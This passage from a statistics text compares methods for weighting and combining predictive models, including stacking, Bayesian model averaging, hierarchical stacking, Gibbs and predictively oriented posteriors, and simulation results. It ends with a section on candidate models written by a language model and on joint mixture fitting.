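Constant weights can be far from ideal when different models are good in different places. Suppose that half of a set of coins land heads with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.7, and the forecaster can see each coin's type. The low model gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the high model 0.8. The best constant weights on the two models are equal, so the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5 for every coin. Its expected log loss is 0.082 nats per toss higher than that of the true probabilities. Weights on the high model of 1/6 for the first type and 5/6 for the second give the true probabilities.

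Letting the weights vary with the input can also help when one model is clearly better overall. Yao and colleagues give an example in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* where the input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is 1 with probability $x$. One model always predicts 0.5, and the other predicts $\sqrt x$. The second has the higher average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the first is better for $x$ between 0.25 and 0.67. The second model's average log score is 0.083 nats below that of the true probabilities. The best constant weights, which give the first model about 0.16, reduce this gap to 0.074, and the best weights at each input reduce it to 0.042. The input-dependent weights use only the second model for $x$ below 0.25, only the first between 0.25 and 0.5, and a mixture that matches the truth exactly above 0.5.

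More information can't worsen the best achievable expected score, since the forecaster can ignore it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this for weights under a different family of scoring rules, with constant weights as the special case of no information. The same argument works for the log score.

Yao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gain when the models are strongly separated, meaning that the best model at each input gives almost every outcome a much higher density than the other models do. If $\rho_X$ is the largest share of inputs on which any one model is best, then using only the best model at each input improves on the best constant pool by at least about $-\log\rho_X$. The best constant pool gives each model a weight close to its share of the inputs, which scales down the best model's density by that share, while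 using only the best model at each input keeps its full density. With two models that are each best on half of the inputs, the gain is about $\log2=0.693$ nats.

This bound assumes that the forecaster knows exactly where each model is best. It also does not apply to the two types of coin, because even the better model there does worse than the other on 30% of tosses.

Input-dependent weights have a further advantage when the inputs in the sample are unrepresentative. If 90% of future coins are of the second type, the best constant weight on the high model rises from 0.50 to 0.77, but the best weight for each type stays the same.

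### The cost of estimating more weights

With 50 groups and eight models, fitting separate weights for each group means estimating 350 free weights instead of seven. Under the earlier approximation, which assumes positive optimal weights, the loss from estimating them with 10,000 observations is about 0.018 nats per observation instead of 0.0004. Separate weights are worthwhile only if the models' relative performance varies enough between groups to make up for this loss.

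*Local Prediction Pools* (2021) identifies learning each model's local performance as the main difficulty when the input is continuous. There is usually only one outcome at each input. If the weights can vary freely, they score highest on the observed data by giving all the weight at each input to whichever model happened to assign that outcome the highest density, which fits only noise.

Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between constant and separate weights. For group $j$ and model $k$, Yao and colleagues write

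$$w_{jk}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_{jl}}},\qquad \alpha_{jk}\sim N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),$$

with $\alpha_{jK}=0$ for the last model. If $\sigma_k$ is near zero for every model, all groups share the same weights. If it is very large, each group has its own. The data determine $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ along with the weights, and the final weights are posterior means. Small groups are pulled strongly towards the shared mean, while in a group of $n_j$ observations the pull shrinks like $1/n_j$. The hierarchical weights therefore have the same limit as separate weights when every group grows. For continuous inputs, a regression replaces the group effects.

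The theorems on the gain cover only the best possible weights, so the evidence for estimated weights comes from examples. Yao and colleagues fitted five logistic regressions to a survey of 3,020 Bangladeshi households to predict whether a household would switch to a neighbour's well with less arsenic. Only 7% of respondents had a high school education. Weights estimated without pooling were nearly all 0 or 1 and gave the worst-calibrated probabilities, while hierarchical stacking had the best log score and calibration over 50 random splits of the data.

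In the election study, with eight models of polls in 50 states, hierarchical stacking also scored best. Constant weights came second and separate state weights third, both ahead of choosing a single model. The advantage of hierarchical stacking was largest early in the campaign and shrank as polls accumulated and the models' forecasts became more alike.

Li, Kang and Li (2021), in *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features*, let the weights vary over time by making them depend on features of the recent past, such as summary statistics from a moving window. These weights reduce to Geweke and Amisano's constant weights when all the feature coefficients are zero. Weights can also vary with the value of the outcome, so that one model can dominate in the tails of the forecast and another in the centre. Steel reports that Kapetanios and co-authors proved in 2015 that the estimated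 weights are consistent and asymptotically normal when the weights are piecewise linear functions of the outcome.

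## Bayesian posteriors over combinations instead of single models

Hierarchical stacking puts a prior and a posterior on the weights, whereas BMA assigns probabilities to the models. BMA assumes that one candidate generated all the observations, and if that were true, a large sample should identify it. BMA's concentration on one wrong model therefore results from this assumption, not from Bayesian inference itself.

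For the coin, the hypothesis means that someone picked either the low or the high coin before the first toss and kept it. Suppose instead that someone picks afresh before every toss, taking the high coin with probability $w$. In general, the probabilities of the data under the two hypotheses are

$$\sum_k p(M_k)\prod_{i=1}^n p_k(y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \prod_{i=1}^n\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i).$$

The expression on the right is a mixture likelihood with an unknown weight vector. BMA is the special case in which the prior allows only weight vectors that give one model all the weight. If the prior covers the whole simplex, the posterior still concentrates, but on the optimal pool, because the prior now includes every pool and the optimal one is closest to the true distribution.

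With a uniform prior on $w$ and 60 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior for the weight on the high model has mean 0.66 and standard deviation 0.08, while BMA gives odds of a trillion to one in favor of that model. The posterior standard deviation matches the standard deviation of the stacking weight across data sets. For fixed candidates and an optimum inside the simplex, these two standard deviations agree in large samples even though every candidate is wrong, because the variance of the log score's slope equals the score's curvature.

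An analyst can also compare the two hypotheses. Getting 60 heads is about 14,000 times more probable if someone picks a coin for every toss than if they keep one coin throughout. Getting 80 heads is about 5.6 times more probable with a single coin.

When the candidates have fixed densities, the logarithm of the mixture likelihood is $n$ times the score that stacking maximises, so the stacking weights are the posterior mode under a uniform prior. Yao and colleagues make the same point about their example with eight normal models.

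### Fitting the components jointly

If the candidates have unknown parameters, the mixture likelihood replaces $p_k(y_i)$ with $p(y_i\mid\theta_k,M_k)$, and the posterior is over the weights and parameters jointly. It concentrates on the weights and parameters that together bring the mixture closest to the true distribution. Stacking instead holds each parameter at the value that is best for its model alone.

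Stacking separately fitted models and fitting their mixture jointly can lead to very different predictions, even in large samples. In an example from *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020), two thirds of the data come from $N(5,1)$ and one third from $N(-5,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu,1)$. Its posterior concentrates at the overall mean, 5/3, where there are almost no data. Stacking two copies of the model doesn't help, because both concentrate at 5/3, and the expected log score is −12.53. Fitting a mixture of the two copies jointly moves one mean to 5 and the other to −5, which raises the score to −2.06.

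Besides slower computation and the risk of worse predictions in small samples, joint fitting has two other drawbacks. If several components can play the same role in the mixture, distinguishing them requires a strong prior. The parameters also mean something different than they do in separate fits, because each component describes only the observations it explains best.

### A Gibbs posterior over the weights

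A posterior over weights does not need a likelihood. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, build one from a proper score. They hold the candidates' forecasts fixed and compute the average loss $L_n(w)$ of each pool on the observed data. They then multiply a prior on the simplex by an exponential of that loss:

$$\pi_n(w)\propto \pi(w)\,\exp\{-\eta\,n\,L_n(w)\}.$$

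Draws from this distribution give an interval for each weight, and their mean gives the forecast weights. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the data influence the distribution relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log score and $\eta=1$, the distribution is the posterior for the weights of a mixture with fixed components.

Wadsworth and Niemi use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the loss. The CRPS is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step function at the observed outcome, integrated over all values. For a pool of forecasts, the CRPS is a quadratic function of the weights, and an analyst can estimate its coefficients from draws from each forecast.

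Their theorem assumes independent observations with a finite mean, candidates that stay fixed as data arrive, a single best weight vector and a prior that puts some probability near it. Under these assumptions, for every $\eta$, the posterior probability that the weights lie more than a given distance from the best vector tends to zero, however small that distance is. The theorem does not cover candidates with estimated parameters, or time series, where the best weights may move, as Wadsworth and Niemi point out.

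The learning rate $\eta$ affects the width of the posterior. For a coin, the CRPS is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so the Gibbs posterior for the weight is a truncated normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{0.72\,\eta n}$. At 100 tosses this is 0.118 for $\eta=1$ and 0.030 for $\eta=15$, and Wadsworth and Niemi use both values of $\eta$ in different experiments. The weight's actual standard deviation across data sets is 0.082, which the posterior matches only at $\eta\approx2.1$, so the reliability of an interval from a Gibbs posterior depends on the choice of $\eta$.

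The target weights also depend on the scoring rule, unless some pool equals the truth. For the candidates $N(3,1)$ and $N(4,1)$ and a truth of $N(3.4,1)$, the best weight on $N(4,1)$ is 0.40 under the CRPS and 0.38 under the log score. If the variance of the truth is 0.1 instead of 1, the best weight is 0.36 under the CRPS and 0 under the log score.

Changing the score does not by itself stop probability from concentrating on one model. Adaptive variable selection, a 2021 method by Lavine, Lindon and West, uses a similar exponential formula to assign probabilities to models rather than to weight vectors. Wadsworth and Niemi found that it, too, often came to favour one candidate as their samples grew.

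### Predictively oriented posteriors

The same change is possible inside a single model, where the parameter values take the place of the candidates. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from a known characterisation of the ordinary posterior. With prior $\Pi$, it is the distribution $Q$ over parameter values that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\log p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)}n .$$

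The KL term penalises departures from the prior. The predictively oriented posterior instead minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)}n .$$

The ordinary posterior minimises the average score of the individual parameter values plus a penalty, whereas the new one minimises the score of their averaged prediction plus a penalty. In both, the penalty becomes negligible as data accumulate. The ordinary criterion is then linear in $Q$, the distribution over parameter values, so putting all the mass on the best value minimises it. The new criterion is then, up to a constant, the KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the truth, and its minimiser can be spread over many values.

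If the model is $N(\theta,1)$ and the truth is $N(0,2)$, the ordinary posterior narrows around $\theta=0$, and its prediction approaches $N(0,1)$, whose expected log score is 0.153 nats below the truth's. The best distribution over $\theta$ is $N(0,1)$, because averaging $N(\theta,1)$ over it gives exactly $N(0,2)$. If the truth is instead $N(0,0.5)$, any spread in $\theta$ makes the prediction worse than $N(0,1)$, so the best distribution is a point mass at zero even though the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification trivial when averaging over parameter values cannot improve on the best single value, and say that a model allows convex recovery when some average equals the truth.

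Their main theorem concerns independent data and any proper score that meets its conditions. It replaces the $n$ under the KL penalty with a learning rate of about $\sqrt n$. In large enough samples:

- if the model is correct, the new posterior predicts worse than the ordinary kind by at most a vanishing amount;
- if misspecification is non-trivial, it has a strictly better expected score, and its excess loss over the best average vanishes;
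- if the model allows convex recovery, its prediction converges to the truth.

For bounded scores the excess shrinks at least as fast as $\log n/\sqrt n$. For the log score, which is unbounded, the theorem requires the average score to converge uniformly over all distributions $Q$, possibly at a slower rate. The theorem concerns predictions. McLatchie and colleagues also prove that the posterior itself converges to the best distribution over parameters. Their proof assumes convex recovery, though they expect the result to hold more widely. When the model is correct and the learning rate is $\sqrt n$, their bound on the distance to the true parameter shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

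For a finite list of fixed densities, the construction becomes stacking with a penalty that pulls the weights towards the prior. With 60 heads in 100 tosses and equal prior weights, the weight on the high model is 0.63 at a learning rate of 10 and 0.66 at a learning rate of 100. Stacking without the penalty gives 0.667.

Unlike ordinary posterior uncertainty, the spread of a predictively oriented posterior reflects how much of the data each parameter value describes best, and more data of the same kind need not reduce it. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 golf putts, with distance as the explanatory variable. The posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. But the data determine only the success rate at each distance, and a single curve of another shape could produce the same rates. The two peaks are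 therefore better evidence that the logistic curve is wrong than that there are two groups of golfers.

### Stacking separate modes

A posterior can have several separate peaks, or modes, and simulation algorithms often get stuck in one of them. Yao and colleagues propose stacking the results of the stuck runs:

1. Run the algorithm many times from widely scattered starting points.
2. If there are many runs, group those that found the same region.
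3. Compute each group's leave-one-out predictive densities, and choose the weights that maximise the pool's leave-one-out score.
4. Add runs until the score stops improving.

Leaving out an observation could move a mode or merge two of them, which would make it unclear which fit belongs to which group. Yao and colleagues avoid refitting by defining the leave-one-out posterior of a group as its full-data posterior divided by the likelihood of the omitted observation and normalised.

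In their worked example, half of the data come from a Cauchy distribution centred at $a$ and half from one centred at $-a$, both with scale 1. The model is a single Cauchy distribution with unknown centre $\mu$ and the same scale. If $a>2$ and the prior is symmetric, the posterior in large samples has two modes, near $\mu=\pm\sqrt{a^2-4}$, which are equally close to the true distribution. As with two tied models, the exact posterior puts nearly all its mass on one mode, and which mode this is keeps changing as data accumulate. The stacking weights tend to one half each.

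At $a=10$ the modes lie at ±9.80. The expected log score tends to $-\log(4\pi a)=-4.83$ for the exact posterior and to −3.14 for the stacked prediction, compared with −3.13 for the true distribution. In a simulation with 100 observations, one mode held almost all of the posterior mass, but stacking gave it a weight of 0.52.

Yao and colleagues also prove that stacking does better when the groups are unequal, provided that the smaller one is large enough to keep its own mode. They rely on Le and Clarke's theorem, with the weakness described earlier, for the general claim that stacking is optimal. The concavity argument covers this case directly, because the posterior concentrates on one point within each mode and the log densities have finite expectations under Cauchy data.

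Stacking modes differs from exact inference only when the posterior has more than one mode. For $a=1.5$ the posterior has a single peak at zero, so stacking gives the same result as exact inference, and both have a shortfall of 0.19 nats. A predictively oriented posterior does not require multiple modes, and its target for the same $a$ puts half the mass at 1.5 and half at −1.5, which reproduces the true distribution.

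### Objections to stacking in the 2018 discussion

All these constructions judge a combination by its predictive score. In the *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, Grünwald and de Heide (2018) question whether that is enough. They fitted 30 nested polynomial regressions to 50 observations from the distribution in which half of the points have no noise. The true curve is flat, but BMA's curve was far from flat, and stacking overfitted in the same way, though less severely. Stacking became comparable to the best method they tried, a tempered form of BMA, at about 80 observations, and BMA did so at about 120. Their software was unstable at these sample sizes, so they regenerated the data until the software's diagnostics were good, which they concede may bias the comparison.

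They attribute the overfitting to what Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression, the effect described earlier in which a large model's Bayesian prediction outscores the closest single distribution by mixing many poor ones. It can also affect leave-one-out scores. Because the candidates are fixed and finite in number, the effect faded as the sample grew. It therefore does not contradict the convergence results, but it limits what an analyst can infer from a good log score in a small sample.

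Yao and colleagues reply that the score should match the goal, but this helps only analysts who know their goal in advance. Grünwald and de Heide had in mind analysts who choose the log score for its general properties and then use the fitted distribution for something else.

Grünwald and de Heide also propose switching, which is BMA over forecasters that follow one model up to some time and another model after it. If a candidate is true, switching settles on the smallest correct model, while stacking may not. If none is true, switching settles on the smallest model that contains the distribution closest to the truth among the candidates. They acknowledge that stacking may come significantly closer to the truth in this case.

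Another discussant, Merlise Clyde, pointed out that if the truth is $N(42,1)$ and the candidates are $N(1,1)$ to $N(8,1)$, stacking can do no better than BMA. Both put all their weight on $N(8,1)$, which has a KL divergence of 578 nats from the truth. Yao and colleagues agreed that stacking is limited to what combinations of the candidate models can represent.

Philip Dawid objected that cross-validation has little theory behind it outside independent data, and preferred to score forecasts in sequence. In their rejoinder, Yao and colleagues agreed with him about forecasting, subject to the stationarity condition described earlier. Some discussants worried about very long lists of models. Yao and colleagues conceded that stacking can then take a lot of computation and be inconsistent, and recommended one large model with a prior that favours few active variables.

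### Tempering the likelihood

The method that did best in Grünwald and de Heide's example raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1 before applying Bayes' theorem. This tempering makes $n$ observations count like $\eta n$, so the prior has more influence. Their version, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ from the data by minimising a loss that mixing bad densities cannot reduce.

Tempering with a fixed power slows concentration, but the posterior still concentrates on the same model. For the coin with a true probability of 0.6 and $\eta=0.1$, a typical lead of 20 heads after 100 tosses gives odds of 16 to 1 for the high model instead of a trillion to one. After 1,000 tosses the typical lead is 200 heads, and the tempered odds also reach a trillion to one. A power of $2.5/n$ would hold the high model's weight near the optimal 2/3, but choosing that power requires knowing the true probability.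 Tempering therefore helps when the aim is to find the closest single distribution and the ordinary posterior is slow to do so, but it does not find the best combination.

### Models closed under mixtures

Neither tempering nor a posterior over combinations is needed to prevent hypercompression if a model is closed under mixtures, meaning that every weighted average of its distributions also belongs to it. The closest distribution in such a model, $\tilde p$, then satisfies the earlier optimality condition for pools:

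$$E\left[\frac{p_\theta(Y)}{\tilde p(Y)}\right]\le1\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

As with pools, the bound extends to the densities of the whole data set if the observations are independent. It still holds after averaging over the prior, and Jensen's inequality then gives $E\log p(y\mid M)\le E\log\tilde p(y)$, so hypercompression cannot occur at any sample size.

In Grünwald and de Heide's example, the closest distribution has a noise variance of 1/2. The expected ratio for the same flat line with variance 1 is infinite, so the condition fails. It also fails in general for logistic regression, because the average of two different logistic curves is not a logistic curve.

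Closure under mixtures is sufficient for the inequality but not necessary. The model $N(\theta,1)$ is not closed under mixtures, yet it satisfies the inequality when the data are uniform with variance 1, and also when they are normal with variance at most 1. The coin model that admits every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 is closed. Its ordinary posterior under a uniform prior is the mixture posterior for the two wrong coins, with $0.2+0.6w$ as the parameter instead of $w$.

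## Simulations comparing the weighting methods

A limit theorem gives the value that the stacking weights approach, but not the sample size needed to get close to it. A simulation can estimate that sample size for one design. The experimenter chooses the true distribution, draws many data sets of each size, and scores every combined forecast on fresh observations. The result may not hold for other candidate models or true distributions.

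### Eight normal candidates

In Yao and colleagues' simplest experiment, the data come from $N(3.4,1)$ and the candidates are eight normal distributions with variance 1 and means $1, 2, \ldots, 8$. The candidates have no parameters to estimate. They drew samples of up to 200 observations, repeated the experiment 500 times and scored each forecast on 200 new observations. Stacking had a higher average log score than BMA except in extremely small samples.

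The optimal pool uses only $N(3,1)$ and $N(4,1)$, because the expected ratio of each of the other six densities to the pool's density is below 1. By the earlier calculations, this pool scores 0.069 nats higher than the single model that BMA approaches. Estimating the weight lowers stacking's score by roughly $1/(2n)$ nats, so stacking should overtake BMA's limit at about seven observations.

BMA needs many more observations to approach its limit. The log odds for $N(3,1)$ against $N(4,1)$ have mean $0.1n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so $N(4,1)$ has the larger BMA weight in 35% of data sets with 15 observations and in 8% of those with 200.

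Yao and colleagues then held the sample size at 15 and added copies of $N(4,1)$ to the list. BMA's score fell as the number of copies grew, while stacking's stayed essentially the same. Ten copies of $N(4,1)$ together outweigh $N(3,1)$ in 58% of data sets, compared with 35% for a single copy. The copies add only $\log 10=2.3$ to the log odds, which the term $0.1n$ eventually outgrows, so they hurt BMA in small samples but not in the limit.

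The simulation also included stacking of means, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error of the point forecast. Weights that give the same mean have the same error, even if the forecast distributions differ. For example, weights of 0.6 on $N(3,1)$ and 0.4 on $N(4,1)$ give a mean of 3.4, as do weights of 0.657 on $N(1,1)$ and 0.343 on $N(8,1)$. The first mixture has a variance of 1.24 and the second has a variance of 12. In the simulation, stacking the means produced broad, oddly shaped forecasts. Stacking the distributions had almost the same squared error, and both did better than BMA.

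### Pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+

The other experiments include two more weighting rules. Write $\ell_{ik}=\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$ for the leave-one-out log score of model $k$ on observation $i$. Pseudo-BMA puts the total of these scores where BMA has the log marginal likelihood:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_i\ell_{ik}\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\sum_i\ell_{ij}\right)}.$$

Pseudo-BMA is less sensitive to priors than BMA, but like BMA, it exponentiates totals that grow with $n$, so it also concentrates on one model. When the candidates have no parameters, as in the normal example, the two methods give identical weights. Geisser and Eddy proposed the corresponding ratios for pairs of models in 1979, and Gronau and Wagenmakers used pseudo-BMA weights in their criticism of leave-one-out methods. Akaike weights are similar, but they penalize the number of parameters instead of using cross-validation.

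Pseudo-BMA+ uses the Bayesian bootstrap to account for the uncertainty in those totals, which come from a finite sample. Each bootstrap draw gives the observations random shares $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ that are non-negative and sum to one, with every such set of shares equally likely. For each draw, the analyst replaces $\sum_i\ell_{ik}$ with $n\sum_i\alpha_i\ell_{ik}$ and computes the weights. The final weights are averages over many draws.

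After 60 heads in 100 tosses, BMA and pseudo-BMA give odds of a trillion to one for the high coin model, while pseudo-BMA+ gives it a weight of about 0.98. After 54 heads, the odds fall to 65,000 to one and the pseudo-BMA+ weight falls to about 0.79.

Pseudo-BMA+ gives less extreme weights, but it is not designed to find the optimal pool. In large samples, its weight on one of two models is approximately $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\bar d/s)$, where $\bar d$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences between their log scores. If one model is closer to the truth, its weight still tends to one. If the two are equally close, the weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample.

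Duplicate models also distort weights based on exponentiated scores. *Bayesian Stacking and Pseudo-BMA weights using the loo package*, Stan's documentation for a widely used program for these calculations, gives an example with four regressions for the energy content of primate milk. Including ten copies of the apparently weakest model, which has no explanatory variables, lowers the best model's weight under exponentiated scores but leaves its stacking weight essentially unchanged.

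### Fifteen regressions with one variable each

Yao and colleagues adapted an experiment by Leo Breiman to create a design with parameters to estimate. The outcome depends on 15 independent covariates, which together explain 80% of its variance, and the noise has variance 1. Each candidate is a regression on just one covariate, so all 15 are wrong. The sample size ranges from 5 to 200, with 100 repetitions and 200 test observations.

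The simulations compared seven methods: stacking of distributions, stacking of means, BMA, pseudo-BMA, pseudo-BMA+, and choosing a single model by its leave-one-out score or by its marginal likelihood. Stacking of distributions did best, even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ beat pseudo-BMA, which performed about as well as BMA. BMA beat choosing a single model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

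The experiment compares the methods on unusually poor candidates that few analysts would use. Each covariate has a mean of 5, but the regressions have no intercept, so each must fit an outcome with a mean of about 36 by a line through the origin. Even with unlimited data, their error variances lie between 43 and 52, whereas the outcome's own variance is only 5. Ignoring the covariates and predicting a constant would do far better. Because no pooled density can exceed the highest peak among its members, every pool's expected log score is at least 1.4 nats per observation below that of the true density.

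The seven methods did not include equal weights, which may be hard to beat for these 15 models. In the discussion published with Yao and colleagues' paper, Christopher Franck repeated the experiment with a version of BMA that first uses part of the data to update each model's prior. The best variant used all but one observation for the update. Its weights stayed nearly equal, and Franck noted that a nearly uniform mixture of the models performs adequately.

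Vassend (2026) reran the experiment in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* and got a different ranking, with pseudo-BMA+ ahead of stacking at sample sizes below 100 and behind it only in larger samples. Stacking's scores were very similar in the two papers, but pseudo-BMA+'s were much higher in the rerun, and Vassend could not find the cause. The rerun's result is plausible, because if nearly equal weights do well on this list, a cautious rule such as pseudo-BMA+ should too. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment supports stacking over pseudo-BMA+ only for samples larger than about 100.

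### Nested regressions that include the truth

In another version of the experiment, candidate $k$ is a regression on the first $k$ covariates, so the largest candidate is true. In large samples, almost every method gave that candidate nearly all the weight. The exceptions were BMA and selection by marginal likelihood, which Yao and colleagues describe as scoring much worse than the rest. They attribute this to the priors, which give each coefficient a standard deviation of 10, although the true coefficients lie between 0.11 and 0.76.

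This failure disappears as the sample grows, because BMA concentrates on the true candidate when the list has exactly one. Here, though, it does so slowly. By the Laplace approximation, at $n=200$ the wide prior and the dimension penalty together lower the log marginal likelihood by about 5 nats for each extra variable, while including the weakest covariate raises the maximised log-likelihood by only about 2. BMA therefore tends to leave that covariate out, and needs roughly 750 observations before it favours the true model.

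Leaving out the weakest covariate loses only about 0.007 nats per observation, though, so wide priors do not seem to explain a large gap at $n=200$. Franck's results also suggest another cause, because updating the priors on part of the data removed most of their influence in this design but never raised the scores substantially above those of ordinary BMA. Franck concluded that stacking's insensitivity to priors is a convenient bonus and not the main reason for its good performance.

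### Samples too small for cross-validation

Stacking was unstable in the nested design when the sample was extremely small. It relies on leave-one-out scores, which vary widely from one small sample to another. The fast method for calculating them from a single fit adds further error when removing one observation changes the posterior substantially.

Yao and colleagues checked the scores by comparing each model's average leave-one-out score with its average score on 200 new observations, using 20 variables and between 30 and 200 observations. The two averages agreed poorly when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. By that rule, the largest regression in the nested design, with 15 coefficients and a noise variance, needs about 80 observations. The size of the error depended on the model's complexity, which matters because the weights compare simple models with complex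 ones.

The software reports a diagnostic, $\hat k$, for each left-out observation, and Yao and colleagues refit the model without that observation when $\hat k$ exceeds 0.7. Grünwald and de Heide's polynomial example suggests that this threshold is too lenient for very small samples. Stacking often gave senseless results when some values of $\hat k$ were above 0.5, most of them below 0.7, and changing the true curve did not help. The largest model in that example has fewer than two observations per parameter. Stacking of means still worked well in the simulations of Zulj and co-authors, with at least 50 observations for 14 covariates.

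### Penalising models that overfit

Vassend proposes a method for small samples that scores the pool on the same data that the models were fitted to, and corrects for overfitting with a penalty. A model's optimism, $o_k$, is the amount by which its total log score on the fitted data exceeds its total on new data of the same size. The analyst estimates it, for example by five-fold cross-validation, and turns the estimates into starting weights $u_k\propto e^{-o_k}$. The final weights minimise

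$$\sum_k w_k\log\frac{w_k}{u_k}-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y,M_k).$$

For a regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the expected optimism is roughly the number of parameters. A model with five more parameters than another therefore starts with about 0.7% of the other's weight. The first sum keeps the weights near these starting values when data are few, and the second sum outgrows the first as data accumulate. The criterion has the same form as the predictively oriented posterior of the previous section with a learning rate of $n$, except that its prior depends on the data. Vassend proves that, if each fitted model converges, the criterion divided by $n$ converges to minus the expected log score at each fixed weight vector. Because the criterion is convex, the earlier concavity argument then extends this result to the weights.

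In the main simulation, the outcome depends on up to 20 covariates, and each of ten candidates is a regression on one to five covariates picked at random. The sample size runs from 10 to 200, with 1,000 repetitions. Vassend compared the new weights with log-score stacking and with weights proportional to the exponential of the cross-validated score, which amount to pseudo-BMA for models of any kind. In very small samples, the new weights and the exponentiated scores both had substantially smaller errors than stacking. In larger samples, the new weights and stacking were equally good, and both beat the exponentiated scores. The new weights varied least between data sets at every sample size. Vassend measured error as the squared error of point forecasts, so this simulation does not show how the methods compare in log score.

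One test used the log score on twelve public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The candidates were six standard methods, including logistic regression and random forests, each trained on 85% of the data. The table gives the average loss on the remaining 15% for half of the data sets. The loss is minus the log score, so lower is better.

| Data set | Observations | Divergence-based | Stacking | Exponentiated scores |
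|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Heart disease | 293 | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.394 |
| Breast cancer | 682 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.418 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Mean of all twelve | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

The new method had the lowest loss on nine of the twelve data sets, counting one tie with stacking. Its lead over stacking was largest on the two smallest sets, at 0.017 and 0.011 nats. Vassend writes that exponentiated scores beat every form of stacking on the four smallest sets, but the reported losses show this only for the two smallest.

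Stacking beat the new method on the two largest data sets. This may be because random forests violate the convergence theorem's assumptions. A random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly at any sample size, so its optimism grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty never becomes negligible. Vassend suggests that non-linear combinations suit some data better. That may explain why other methods did best on these sets, but it is a less likely explanation for stacking's advantage, because log-score stacking is as linear as the new method.

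### Candidate models written by a language model

Justin Domke's Large Language Bayes (2025) has a language model write many statistical models from a verbal description of a problem, then fits each one and combines them by BMA. The models may not include a true one. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces BMA with a form of stacking.

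Their version of stacking replaces each leave-one-out density with a lower bound that is easier to compute for these models, and adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards the BMA weights. Because the bound is tighter for some models than for others, it can shift weight towards models whose posteriors are easy to approximate.

The three tasks were to predict a county's expected annual loss from hurricanes, from inland flooding and from wildfire. The language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs for each task. Bhide and colleagues dropped duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and scored the combined forecasts on 10 others.

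| Task | BMA weights | Stacking weights | BMA log score | Stacking log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 on program 139 | 0.759 on 1, 0.238 on 65, 0.003 on 129 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 on program 24 | 0.588 on 24, 0.412 on 13 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 on program 83 | 0.666 on 138, 0.334 on 83 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

After only 20 observations, BMA concentrated its weight on one program in every task. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs but scored almost the same. In the flooding task, moving 41% of the weight to program 13 would have worsened the score by up to 0.53 nats per county if that program had predicted the ten counties badly. The score was unchanged to three decimal places, so the two programs probably make almost the same predictions for those counties. They may differ mainly in their priors, which can change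 BMA weights greatly.

Bhide and colleagues regard the more even weights as a better representation of uncertainty about the models, but when two programs predict alike, the division of weight between them is nearly arbitrary. The scores also show that the candidates were poor. In the flooding task, both combined forecasts gave at least one of the ten counties a density of $e^{-37}$ or less. No weighting rule can fix this if every candidate fails on the same county. Ten test counties per task are too few to establish that either method predicts better.

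### Joint fitting in small and large samples

According to the theorem of Zischke and colleagues, fitting weights and parameters jointly gives a higher expected score than stacking in large samples. Yao and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with at most 50 observations. The outcome depended on three covariates, whose correlation ranged from −0.3 to 0.9, and each candidate used one of them. Yao and colleagues fitted a Bayesian mixture of the three regressions and compared it with weighted combinations of the separately fitted models, using 100 test observations in each of 100 repetitions. Stacking and pseudo-BMA+ beat the mixture in all cases, and the mixture took about 30 times as long to compute.

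The mixture does poorly partly because each of its slopes depends mainly on the observations that its component explains best, whereas stacking estimates each slope from all the observations. With 12 observations and equal weights, each component has about four observations. The instability of overlapping components, mentioned earlier, also contributes. The number of parameters does not explain the result, since both methods estimate three slopes, three noise variances and two free weights.

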